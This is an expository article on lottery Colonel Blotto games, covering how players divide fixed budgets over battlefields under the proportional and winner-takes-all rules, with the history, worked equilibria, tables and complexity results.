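# Lottery Colonel Blotto games: dividing a fixed budget over several battlefields under the proportional rule

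## The Colonel Blotto game and its parts

A Colonel Blotto game is a model of competition from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Two players each divide a fixed budget over several contests, called battlefields. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's division. In the classic version, the player who spends more on a battlefield wins all of it. In the lottery version, a player's chance of winning a battlefield, or the share of it they receive, equals their fraction of the total spent there. A player who contributes 3 of the 5 units spent on a battlefield has a 60 percent chance of winning it.

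Most uses of the game are civilian. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) lists firms that spread advertising money over markets, parties that spend campaign money on voters, and attackers and defenders of computer systems who spread effort over possible targets.

### The model

Call the players A and B, give them budgets X and Y, and number the battlefields from 1 to n. A spends a_j on battlefield j and B spends b_j. An allocation is the full list of one player's amounts, none of them negative, with a sum no larger than the budget. Battlefield j is worth v_j, and V is the sum of the values. If p_j is the chance that A wins battlefield j, then A's expected payoff is

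p_1·v_1 + p_2·v_2 + … + p_n·v_n,

and B's is whatever remains of V. The formula that turns a_j and b_j into p_j is the contest success function. Under the winner-takes-all rule p_j is 1 if a_j is larger than b_j and 0 if it is smaller. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side.

Any budget a player leaves unspent is worth nothing, like a grant that expires at the end of the year. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, point out that if players could instead buy as many units as they liked at a constant price, and simply added up their winnings, the game would split into n unrelated contests that could be solved separately. A fixed budget ties the battlefields together because a unit spent on one is unavailable for the others, so its opportunity cost is what it would have earned elsewhere.

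### Three battlefields and six units

Suppose there are three battlefields worth 1 each, and each player has six indivisible units. A spreads them evenly, (2, 2, 2). If B expects this, B can play (3, 3, 0), which gives up the third battlefield and takes the first two. No allocation earns B more against (2, 2, 2), so (3, 3, 0) is a best reply. But if A expects (3, 3, 0), A can play (4, 1, 1) and take the first and third battlefields.

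This works against any allocation. The largest of the opponent's three amounts must be at least 2, since the average is 2. A player can abandon that battlefield and put one unit more than the opponent on each of the other two. The opponent has at most 4 units on those two, so the reply uses at most 6 units and wins two battlefields out of three. Under winner-takes-all, a player whose allocation the opponent can predict therefore loses.

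A pure strategy is one definite allocation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The example has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The two payoffs always add up to 3, so for any pair of allocations at least one player gets 1.5 or less, and that player could get 2 by switching to a better reply to the other's allocation.

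Unequal budgets rarely produce a pure equilibrium. With n battlefields of equal value, A can put B's whole budget on every battlefield if X is at least n times Y, and then A wins everything (at exactly n times, A must also win the ties). If X is smaller than that, Kovenock and Roberson note, no pure equilibrium exists. With at least three battlefields and divisible units, this follows from how each player could respond to the other's allocation. If A is the richer player and foresees B's allocation, A can outspend B everywhere and win all n battlefields. If B foresees A's allocation, B can put everything where A has spent least and win at least one. In a pure equilibrium, A would therefore have to win at least n battlefields and B at least one, but there are only n. With equal budgets, each player could win all but one battlefield by foreseeing the other's allocation, and these wins also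 add up to more than n.

What remains is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy draws an allocation at random, with probabilities that the player chooses beforehand. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, give an equilibrium for exactly this example, in which both players use the following mixture:

| Allocation | Number of orderings | Probability of each ordering | Together |
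|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 1/20 | 3/10 |

On any single battlefield, the mixture puts 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with probability 1/5 each. An opponent who spends s units there, with s at most 4, wins with probability s/5 and ties with probability 1/5, for an expected payoff of s/5 + 1/10. If the opponent spends all six units with at most 4 on each of the three battlefields, the total is 6/5 + 3/10 = 1.5. A fifth unit on one battlefield adds only 1/10, where it would have added 1/5 elsewhere, so spending more than 4 on a battlefield brings the total below 1.5. No split earns more than 1.5 against the mixture, and the mixture earns 1.5 against itself, so when both players use it, neither gains by changing.

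A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Because this game is constant-sum and B can never expect more than 1.5 against A's mixture, A can never expect less than 1.5, even if B knows the probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret. As Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, John von Neumann's minimax theorem also implies that a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game, so the game has a definite value for each player.

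This property fails if a tied battlefield counts for nobody, because the total then depends on the number of ties. Under that rule, which Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also analyze, the mixture is still an equilibrium, but each player's expected payoff falls to 1.2.

However, equilibrium play is far from unique. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that when the number of battlefields is even and the budget divides evenly among them, every allocation with at most twice the even share on each battlefield belongs to some equilibrium. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein ran an experiment with six battlefields and 120 units, which allows 234,531,275 allocations, and many of these belong to some equilibrium.

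### From Borel to Friedman

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, several years before von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. One of his cases had three battlefields and seven units per side. In 1938 Borel and Jean Ville constructed equilibria for three battlefields and equal budgets.

The name Colonel Blotto is older than the 1950 memorandum to which Paarporn and Marden credit it. Oliver Gross and R. Wagner wrote that memorandum for RAND, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, trace the name to a book of puzzles by Hubert Phillips, who wrote as "Caliban". They cite an edition of 1933, while Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the colonel's first appearance to 1924. In the puzzle, Blotto has four units to send against three enemy units, which are spread in some unknown way over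 four mountain fortresses, and he scores for enemy units overcome as well as for fortresses taken. By 1949 the statistician John Tukey was already writing of Blotto as someone readers ought to know.

*A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950) solves several cases of the game with divisible forces and hills that may differ in value. It covers two hills with any budgets, three hills with equal budgets, and any larger number of equally valuable hills with equal budgets. For three hills, Blotto draws a triangle whose side lengths equal the hills' values, inscribes a circle in it, and raises a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a point at random on the hemisphere's surface and drops it straight down into the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, and he divides his forces in proportion to their areas. If one hill is worth at least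 as much as the other two together, no proper triangle exists, and he sends everything to that hill.

The construction works because, by a fact about spheres, the dropped point's distance from each side is equally likely to take any value between zero and the circle's diameter. The force on each hill is then equally likely to be anything from zero to twice that hill's proportional share of the budget. With three equal hills, the maximum is two thirds of the budget, just as players in the small example put at most four of their six units on a battlefield. Weinstein's *Two notes on the blotto game* later gave a simpler mixture with the same property. The allocations in this mixture all lie along a one-dimensional curve, whereas those in the older solutions are spread over an area.

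Friedman (1958) introduced the proportional rule to this family of games in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, written while he was at M&M's Candies, about how a company should divide its advertising by area and by medium. In one of his models, a side that spends a_j on battlefield j against its rival's b_j receives a_j/(a_j + b_j) of that battlefield, and the equilibrium requires no randomising. Brian Roberson characterised the equilibria of the classic game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable battlefields only in 2006, and much of the present literature dates from his paper.

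### What varies within the family

Versions of the Colonel Blotto game differ first in their outcome rule. The two most common rules are winner-takes-all and the proportional rule, which Kovenock and Roberson call the auction and lottery contest success functions. Budgets may be equal or unequal. If the players have equal budgets and agree on the battlefields' values, they are interchangeable, so each can expect half of V in a constant-sum game.

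The values deserve more care, because three cases behave differently and the literature has a word for each:

- In a homogeneous game every battlefield has the same value, and it has that value for both players.
- In a heterogeneous game the battlefields differ in value, but the players agree about each one.
- In a generalized game the players may disagree, so that battlefield j is worth v_Aj to A and v_Bj to B.

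Homogeneous and heterogeneous games are constant-sum, at least when the players care only about total value and no battlefield's value goes unclaimed. Generalized games usually are not. Suppose A values three battlefields at 3, 2 and 1, and B values them at 1, 2 and 3. If A wins the first two and B the third, A gets 5 and B gets 3, a total of 8. If B wins the first and A the other two, A gets 3 and B gets 1, a total of 4. The players can therefore gain jointly, and the guarantees of the minimax theorem no longer apply. Under winner-takes-all, Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, find ranges of budgets and values for which several equilibria exist with different payoffs. Vu and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had settled whether the generalized classic game always has an equilibrium.

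The game can also have more than two players. Under winner-takes-all, a player must then outbid all the others on a battlefield to win it, as in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020). Under the proportional rule, each player receives a share of the battlefield's value equal to their share of the total spending there.

Models also differ in the players' objectives. Under the total-value objective, a player maximises the expected sum of the values won. Under the majority objective, a player maximises the chance of winning more than half of the total value. Some models give the two sides different aims, such as a defender who must hold every target and an attacker who needs only one. Finally, one player may move first and the other reply, or the battles may come one after another, so that players know the early results before they spend on later battles. Unless stated otherwise, the game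 has two players, the total-value objective and simultaneous moves.

### General Lotto is not the lottery game

The General Lotto game is easily confused with the lottery game because of its name. Hart (2008) introduced it under that name in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*. In a General Lotto game, the budget need hold only on average. A player with six units and three battlefields could draw the amount for each battlefield separately, from 0 to 4 with equal chances. The total could be anything from 0 to 12 units, but it averages 6. The higher spender still wins the whole battlefield, so chance enters only through the players' own draws. In the lottery game, the budget must hold every time, and a player who spends less on a battlefield can still win it.

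General Lotto is useful because it removes the hardest step in solving the classic game. Under winner-takes-all and the total-value objective, payoffs depend only on how likely each player is to place each amount on each battlefield. These probabilities are fairly easy to find, but it is hard to combine them into allocations that never exceed the budget, as the table above does for six units. Anyone who does this for a General Lotto solution has also solved the Colonel Blotto game.

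In a homogeneous General Lotto game with n battlefields, where A is the richer player with budget X, both players put anything up to 2X/n on a battlefield, which is twice A's even share. A poorer player whose entire budget is less than 2X/n cannot stake that much in a Colonel Blotto game, and so does worse than in General Lotto. With ten battlefields, this happens when the poorer player has less than a fifth of the richer player's budget.

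Hart (2016) solves the Captain Lotto game in *Allocation Games with Caps*. This is a Lotto game with an upper limit on the amounts, and the higher number also wins. "Lottery Blotto" refers to games in which the lower spender has a chance of winning. Many writers reserve the name for the proportional rule, but the Generalized Lottery Blotto game of Vu and colleagues allows any contest success function, with winner-takes-all as a special case.

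## How the proportional rule differs from winner-takes-all

If B puts 15 units on a battlefield, A loses it with 14 units and wins it with 16 under the winner-takes-all rule. Under the proportional rule, A has about a 48 percent chance of winning it with 14 units and a 52 percent chance with 16. In general, if A spends a_j and B spends b_j on battlefield j, A's chance p_j of winning it is a_j/(a_j + b_j) under the proportional rule. Under winner-takes-all, p_j is 1 if A spends more than B, 1/2 if they spend the same, and 0 if A spends less.

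Which rule fits depends mostly on how much chance affects the contest. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, recommend winner-takes-all where outside noise hardly affects the result, and the proportional rule where victory depends substantially on chance. Paarporn and Marden consider the proportional rule well suited to competition for markets and investment in computer security, where partial rewards are realistic.

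### A chance or a share

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, interprets p_j as either a player's probability of winning the whole prize or the proportion of the prize that the player receives. Someone who holds 25 of the 40 tickets in a raffle has a 62.5 percent chance of winning an indivisible prize. A firm that pays for 25 of the 40 advertisements in a town may instead get 62.5 percent of the customers.

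For a risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average amount won, the two readings are equivalent. In general, a player's expected utility is a sum over every possible combination of wins and losses, and eight battlefields have 256 of these. Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, proves that under risk neutrality this sum simplifies to p_1·v_1 + … + p_n·v_n, which is also what a player gets for certain under the share reading. Robson assumes that the battles are statistically independent, but the result holds without that assumption because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

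The proportional rule can set either a player's share of each battlefield's value or the chance of winning all of it, and the difference matters to a player who cares about risk. If A spends 25 and B spends 15 on each of eight battlefields worth 1, A gets exactly 5 when the rule sets shares, which a cautious player would prefer. When the rule sets chances, A gets 5 on average. If the battles are also independent, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and A wins all eight about once in 43 plays.

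Under either reading, the proportional rule is undefined on a battlefield where nobody spends, since it gives 0/0. The usual convention, described in Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest functions* (2013), gives each of two players one half. Robson uses the same convention unless one player has a head start. This leaves one jump in an otherwise smooth rule, because any positive amount takes the whole battlefield from an opponent who spends nothing. In equilibrium, both players therefore spend something on every battlefield. If B spent nothing on one, A would want to take it with the smallest possible amount, but there is no smallest positive amount.

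### Why one definite allocation can be enough

Away from that jump, the proportional rule has diminishing returns. If B spends 15 units on a battlefield, A gets half of it by spending 15, two thirds by spending 30, three quarters by spending 45, and four fifths by spending 60. In general, p_j rises with a_j at the rate b_j/(a_j + b_j)², which falls as a_j grows.

Under the proportional rule, diminishing returns remove the reason to randomise. If A tosses a coin to choose between spending 8 and 20 on a battlefield where B spends 15, A's expected share is the average of 8/23 and 20/35, or 46 percent. If A always spends the average amount, 14, the share is 14/29, or 48 percent. The same comparison holds on every battlefield and against any strategy of B's, random or not, and the average of several allocations within the budget is also within the budget. A mixed strategy therefore never earns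 more than its average allocation. Under winner-takes-all, the coin toss wins A the battlefield half the time, while always spending 14 wins nothing.

Secrecy matters much less under the proportional rule. In the winner-takes-all game with three battlefields and six units, a player whose allocation is predictable loses. Under the proportional rule, each player's equilibrium allocation is fixed and is the best reply to the other's, so learning the opponent's allocation in advance would not change what a player does. The next section proves that when the players agree on the battlefields' values, spending in proportion to value is the only equilibrium.

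### Budgets of 200 and 120

Chowdhury and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with eight battlefields of equal value, in which A had 200 units and B had 120. They used Roberson's 2006 solution to predict play under winner-takes-all.

In that solution, A spends a random amount on each battlefield, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. B spends nothing on a given battlefield with probability 0.4 and otherwise chooses an amount the same way A does. On average, A spends 25 per battlefield, or 200 in all, and B spends 0.6 × 25 = 15, or 120 in all, which matches their budgets. Chowdhury and colleagues call A's strategy "stochastic complete coverage" and B's "guerilla warfare".

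Neither player can improve on this. If B spends y units on a battlefield, with y at most 50, B wins it with probability y/50. With 120 units, B therefore wins 120/50 = 2.4 battlefields on average, however the units are divided, as long as no battlefield gets more than 50. Units beyond 50 on one battlefield are wasted. If A spends x units on a battlefield, with x at most 50, A wins it with probability 0.4 + 0.6x/50, since B spends nothing there 40 percent of the time. With 200 units over eight battlefields, A wins 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6 on average. Since 2.4 and 5.6 add up to 8, each player already gets the most that the other's strategy allows. As fractions of the total value, the payoffs are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

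By this calculation, B would also win 2.4 battlefields with a flat 15 on each. B randomises only because A could answer a flat 15 with 16 everywhere and win all eight. A flat 25 would also be unsafe for A, because B could put 30 on each of four battlefields and take half the total value.

Each player must also make the random amounts add up to the budget on every draw. This is easy for A, who can group the battlefields into four pairs, draw a number u between 0 and 50 for each pair, and spend u on one battlefield and 50 − u on the other. It is harder for B, whose mixture below follows a method from *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026). B shuffles the battlefields, leaves three of them empty, and picks a row of the table with the probability shown. B then draws one random fraction between 0 and 1 and sets every entry in that row to the point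 that fraction of the way from its first number to its second.

| Probability | Two battlefields, each | Two others, each | A fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 to 10 | 10 to 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50 to 0 | 10 to 35 | 0 to 50 |
| 0.25 | 10 to 35 | 50 to 0 | 0 to 50 |
| 0.15 | 50 to 35 | 10 to 0 | 0 to 50 |
| 0.15 | 10 to 0 | 50 to 35 | 0 to 50 |

Halfway along the second row, for instance, B spends 25, 25, 22.5, 22.5 and 25, which totals 120, as does every other draw. Over all the rows, every amount between 0 and 50 is equally likely on each of the four paired battlefields. A battlefield is empty with probability 0.4, the sum of 3/8 from the shuffle and 1/8 × 0.20 from the first row.

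Under the proportional rule, neither player needs to randomize. A spends 25 on every battlefield and B spends 15, so A's payoff is 25/40 = 0.625 and B's is 0.375. If B shifts 5 units from one battlefield to another, B's expected winnings on those two fall from 0.75 to 10/35 + 20/45, or about 0.73. B also does worse with the guerrilla approach. Spending 24 units on each of five battlefields and nothing on the other three would win B only 2.4 battlefields on average instead of 3.

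### Other budgets

Under winner-takes-all, the weaker player, B, gets 0.30 of the total value because B spends on only a fraction Y/X of the battlefields, here 0.6, and wins half the time on those. The odds there are even because both players draw their spending from the same distribution. B's payoff is therefore Y/(2X) of the total value. Under the proportional rule it is Y/(X + Y), whatever the number of battlefields. This is larger whenever Y is less than X, because X + Y is then less than 2X.

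The formula Y/(2X) holds for n equal battlefields as long as Y/X is between 2/n and 1. Below that, B cannot afford the largest stake, 2X/n, and the solution changes. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrects the statement of the 2006 theorem for the range from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n, where the weaker player's payoff is 2/n − 2X/(n²·Y). A narrow band between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) needs a separate treatment. At 1/n or less, A wins everything. With eight battlefields and 200 units for A, B's payoff is as follows:

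| B's budget | Winner-takes-all | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 160 | 0.400 | 0.444 |
| 120 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| 40 | 0.094 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.091 |

With 40 units, B stakes nothing on any given battlefield three-quarters of the time and otherwise stakes an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 40. A stakes exactly 40 a quarter of the time and a random smaller amount otherwise. This requires that A win ties at 40. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) adopts this convention so that A need not bid slightly more than 40.

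A weak player is better off under the proportional rule, and the relative gain grows as their budget shrinks. With 120 units, B's payoff under the proportional rule is 1.25 times the payoff under winner-takes-all. With 80 units it is 1.43 times, and with 20 units B still gets something, compared with nothing under winner-takes-all.

### Where the ratio comes from

Why should a player's chance be exactly a/(a + b), and not some other smooth function that rises with a and falls with b? One answer comes from marketing. Many models of competing brands simply assume that a firm's market share equals its marketing effort divided by everyone's effort. Bell, Keeney and Little (1974), in *A Market Share Theorem*, a memorandum whose published version followed in 1975, derive the formula from more basic assumptions. They give each seller a number called its attraction, which may depend on advertising,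 price, service and much else, and they assume that

- no attraction is negative, and at least one is positive;
- a seller with zero attraction has no market share;
- sellers with equal attraction have equal shares;
- when a competitor's attraction rises by a fixed amount, the effect on a seller's share is the same whichever competitor it was.

It follows that each seller's share is its attraction divided by the total attraction. To see why, take ten sellers with an attraction of 1 each, so that each has a tenth of the market. Now move the attraction of two of them to a third seller, which then has 3. By the last assumption, this doesn't change the shares of the other seven, so each still has a tenth. The two sellers left with zero get nothing, so the third seller must have the remaining three tenths.

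Two limits of the theorem matter for Blotto games. First, its last assumption restricts nothing when there are only two sellers, since each has only one competitor, so the argument then works only if the same rule also covers larger markets. Second, attraction need not equal spending. Bell and colleagues note that one could dispute the equal-shares assumption if attraction were just advertising, because other things also influence market share. The theorem justifies dividing each seller's attraction by the total, but the proportional rule also needs attraction to be proportional to spending.

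Skaperdas's *Contest success functions* (1996) derives players' chances of winning from a set of axioms. The key axiom is that the outcome between any two players depends only on their own efforts. Together with the other axioms, this gives a player who spends effort a against one opponent's effort b a chance f(a)/(f(a) + f(b)) of winning, for some increasing function f. Jia and colleagues explain that if the chances stay the same when every player multiplies their effort by the same number, as when budgets are counted in cents instead of dollars, then f(a) is a power of a and the chances depend only on the ratio of the efforts. Any positive power has this property, so the proportional rule, which uses the first power, requires an additional assumption, discussed in a later section. Robson points out that Bell had proved one direction of Skaperdas's result much earlier in the marketing literature.

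A model of luck can also produce the formula. Jia and colleagues describe a research contest, due to Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, in which each firm pays for a number of independent experiments and the firm with the best single result wins the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to give the best result, so a firm that pays for 25 of 40 experiments wins with probability 25/40. Another derivation, by Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley, multiplies each player's effort by a random factor from an exponential distribution and gives the prize to the player with the higher product, which also gives exactly a/(a + b). The proportional rule describes how raffles and patent races of this kind work, but it is an approximation for an election or a cyberattack, and it is popular largely because it is convenient.

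### Hirshleifer's objection

Hirshleifer argued in 1989 that economists had neglected a second family of rules, distinct from ratio rules. Under a ratio rule, a side that spends nothing loses everything as soon as the other side spends anything. In contests where players keep whatever they don't spend, this rules out both peace and surrender, although both happen in practice. Two rivals can never both stay at zero, because either could raise its share from 50 to 100 percent by spending a tiny amount. Nor can one side fight while the other gives up, because the side that is fighting would want to cut its spending towards zero.

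Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(b − a))),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and k measures how strongly a given difference counts. A player who spends nothing still keeps something. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, it is an equilibrium for both to spend nothing and take 50 each. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the keener side spends 65.8 and the other submits. The keener side then gets 93.3 percent of the prize, and the side that submits gets 6.7 percent without spending anything.

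Hirshleifer also had a military reason for preferring the difference rule. An army gains most when its force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so returns should increase until the two sides are equal, as they do under the difference rule. Under a ratio rule, returns increase only if the exponent is above 1, and even then they stop increasing before the sides are equal. Hirshleifer expected the ratio rule to fit fighting on uniform ground with full information and no fatigue, and the difference rule to fit fighting where there are refuges, information is poor and victors are tired.

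In a Blotto game with fixed budgets, the objection is weaker, because neither player gains by saving money and so there is no general peace to explain. But it still applies to single battlefields, which real campaigners sometimes abandon and which the proportional rule never leaves empty. The difference rule can also make an equal split a poor choice. In the example with eight battlefields and k = 0.04, if A spends 25 and B spends 15 on each, B wins 3.21 battlefields on average. If B instead spends 30 on four battlefields and nothing on the others, the average rises to 3.28. B gains by concentrating because under the equal split it is behind everywhere, in the range where returns to spending increase. The equilibrium of the proportional game therefore depends on more than the smoothness of the rule. Jia and colleagues give a related reason why the difference form is less common in applied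 work: several well-specified models that use it have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

### How hard each game is to solve

Under the proportional rule, if the players agree on what each battlefield is worth, each can calculate their equilibrium allocation by hand, multiplying their budget by each battlefield's share of the total value. Some variants are nearly as easy to solve. *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests* (2025) gives a four-step procedure with explicit formulas for Blotto games that combine a modified proportional rule with linear costs of taking part.

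Under winner-takes-all, players must randomize over a vast number of allocations. With 120 indivisible units and eight battlefields, B has about 89 billion possible allocations, and A, with 200 units, has about 2.9 trillion. An algorithm can avoid listing them all by working with the probability of each amount on each battlefield, as long as it checks that these probabilities can be combined within the budget. Since the 2010s, researchers have known how to find exact equilibria of the two-player, constant-sum game with whole units in time polynomial in the budgets and the number of battlefields.

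Bichler and Ghosh published the first comparable method for divisible budgets and arbitrary common values in November 2026. They scale the budgets to 1 and b, with b at most 1, scale the values to sum to 1, and prove two main results.

The general result is an algorithm that works for any two budgets and any battlefield values, as long as the players agree on those values. For any chosen margin ε, it finds strategies from which neither player could gain more than a fraction ε of the total value by changing. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/ε, and for a fixed ε it grows almost in proportion to the input. The algorithm does not provide exact equilibria for every case.

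The other result is an algorithm that computes an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields, provided no battlefield is worth more than b/2. The payoffs are then 1 − b/2 and b/2. The example above meets this condition, since each battlefield is worth 0.125 and b/2 is 0.3. For n equal battlefields, the condition becomes b ≥ 2/n, as in Roberson's solution. The algorithm starts from the equilibrium of the General Lotto game and combines the amounts into allocations that always meet the budget. The result is exact only if the computer handles real numbers perfectly, but an ordinary computer can approximate it as closely as desired. The method also extends to players who value the battlefields differently, but only if a further condition holds.

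It might seem enough to divide the budgets into very small units and solve the resulting game with the older algorithms. Bichler and Ghosh show that this can fail. Take two equally valuable battlefields, 9 units for A and 6 for B. With whole units, the following is an equilibrium:

- A plays (2, 7) and (6, 3) with probability 1/3 each, and (4, 5) and (7, 2) with probability 1/6 each.
- B plays (0, 6), (3, 3) and (6, 0) with probability 1/3 each.

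B's payoff is a third of the total value, and no other division into whole units earns B more. But if B can split units, (2.5, 3.5) beats A on one battlefield against every allocation except (4, 5), and so earns 5/12 of the total value, a gain of 1/12. Smaller units do not remove the problem, because each finer division of the same budgets has an equilibrium in which B could gain by splitting units further. This happens because an arbitrarily small addition turns a tie into a win. Under the proportional rule, a small shift of the budget between contested battlefields changes the payoffs only slightly.

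Winner-takes-all becomes much harder to solve when there are more players and they value the battlefields differently. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) proves that when many players have three units each and tied players share a battlefield equally, finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. This class includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for its hardest problems. The Blotto problem is easy when each player has one unit, and the two-unit case is open.

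Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that five players are enough to make the problem this hard, although their budgets may then be large. If every player who ties for the highest amount receives the battlefield's full value instead of a share, they can quickly find an exact pure-strategy equilibrium for any number of players.

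## Equilibrium when the players agree on the values

Friedman solved the two-player game under the proportional rule for players who agree on what each battlefield is worth. The game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players spend on every battlefield in proportion to its value:

a_j = X·v_j/V and b_j = Y·v_j/V.

A receives X/(X + Y) of the total value, on average or as a share, and B receives Y/(X + Y).

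Suppose three battlefields are worth 5, 3 and 2, so the total value V is 10, and the budgets are 60 for A and 40 for B. In equilibrium, A spends 30, 18 and 12, and B spends 20, 12 and 8. A has a 60 percent chance of winning each battlefield, so A expects to win 6 of the 10 and B expects 4.

Cutting the battlefields into pieces of equal value shows why spending should be proportional to value. A battlefield worth 5 is equivalent to five battlefields worth 1 as long as both players spread their spending there evenly, because the ratio between their spending is then the same in every piece. The example becomes ten battlefields worth 1 each, with A spending 6 units and B spending 4 on every one, so spending in proportion to value is the same as spending equally on each unit of value. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to solve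 a version in which one player moves first.

### Finding the allocation

A's payoff rises at the rate v_j·b_j/(a_j + b_j)² as A spends more on battlefield j, and B's rises at the rate v_j·a_j/(a_j + b_j)² as B spends more there. In equilibrium both players spend something on every battlefield. A's rate must therefore be the same on all of them, since otherwise A would gain by moving money from a battlefield with a low rate to one with a high rate. The same holds for B. Let λ_A and λ_B be the two common rates.

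Robson divides one condition by the other. Most of it cancels and leaves

b_j/a_j = λ_A/λ_B.

The right-hand side is the same for every battlefield, so B's spending is the same multiple of A's on each one. Summing over all battlefields shows that this multiple is Y/X, which is two thirds in the example.

Now put b_j = (Y/X)·a_j back into A's rate, which becomes

v_j·X·Y/(a_j·(X + Y)²).

In this expression, only v_j and a_j vary across battlefields, so the rate can be equal everywhere only if a_j is proportional to v_j. A's amounts must add up to X, so a_j = X·v_j/V. B's amount on each battlefield is the fixed multiple of a_j.

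An allocation that gives B the same marginal return on every battlefield is B's only best reply, because returns diminish as B spends more. Liu and colleagues give the second derivative of B's payoff on battlefield j as −2·v_j·a_j/(a_j + b_j)³, which is negative whenever A spends anything there. The same holds for A.

The common rates are also the marginal values of the players' budgets. λ_A equals V·Y/(X + Y)², or 0.04 in the example, and λ_B equals V·X/(X + Y)², or 0.06. An extra unit of budget in the example is therefore worth 50% more to B, the poorer player, than to A.

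Robson shows that when one battlefield's value rises, both players move money to it from all the others. If the first battlefield's value doubles to 10, A's spending on the three battlefields changes from 30, 18 and 12 to 40, 12 and 8, although the second and third are worth the same as before. Both players gain, with expected payoffs of 9 and 6 out of a total of 15, because their chances of winning each battlefield haven't changed and there is more to win.

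According to Robson, Friedman instead treated the game as strictly competitive and looked for a saddle point, a pair of allocations at which A cannot raise A's payoff and B cannot lower it. In a constant-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

### What a proportional allocation guarantees

The derivation so far assumes that both players choose well, but spending in proportion to value guarantees a player a minimum payoff however the rival spends. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages. *Competition Among Asymmetric Sellers With Fixed Supply* (Feige, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2013) uses this argument for advertisers with equal budgets who divide their money among websites. It also works for unequal budgets.

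Let w_j = v_j/V be battlefield j's part of the total value, so that A spends w_j·X there. Let B spend any amounts b_j, and define z_j = b_j/w_j. This is the budget B would need in order to spend as heavily, per unit of value, on every battlefield as on battlefield j. A's chance of winning battlefield j is then

w_j·X/(w_j·X + b_j) = X/(X + z_j),

and A's payoff, as a fraction of V, is the average of X/(X + z_j) over the battlefields, weighted by w_j.

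The curve X/(X + z) is convex in z, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. By Jensen's inequality, the weighted average of its heights at the z_j is at least its height at their weighted average, and the two are equal only if all the z_j are equal. The weighted average of the z_j is the sum of the b_j, B's total spending, which can't exceed Y. So A gets at least X/(X + Y) of the total value, and gets more unless B also spends the whole budget in proportion to value.

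Suppose B puts all 40 units on the first battlefield in the example. The z_j are then 80, 0 and 0, and their weighted average is 40. A wins the first battlefield with probability 60/140, or about 43 percent, and is sure of the other two, for an expected 7.14. B gets 5 × 40/70, or about 2.86, instead of 4. B's other options against A's 30, 18 and 12 are no better than the proportional one:

| B's allocation | B's expected value |
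|---|---|
| 20, 12, 8 | 4.00 |
| 13⅓ on each | 3.87 |
| 25, 15, 0 | 3.64 |
| 40, 0, 0 | 2.86 |
| 0, 24, 16 | 2.86 |
| 0, 0, 40 | 1.54 |

Small mistakes reduce a player's payoff only slightly. An even split over the three battlefields does not depend on their values, yet it lowers B's payoff by only 0.13. Giving up the first battlefield lowers B's payoff as much as giving up the other two, because either way B fights for half of the total value, with 8 units per unit of value against A's 6.

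The guarantee also holds on average if B randomizes, since the inequality applies to averages over B's draws as well as over battlefields. A doesn't need to know B's budget, because Y does not appear in the formula for a_j. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2017) reports an experiment in which each player had 120 tokens and the battlefields were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10. The proportional allocation is 42, 36, 30 and 12, and it would be the same against a rival with 12 tokens or 1,200.

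By the same argument, B can guarantee Y/(X + Y) of the total value V. The two guarantees add up to V, so neither player can get more than their own guarantee against a rival who spends in proportion to value. The safe allocation is therefore a best response when the rival also uses it, and both players using it is an equilibrium.

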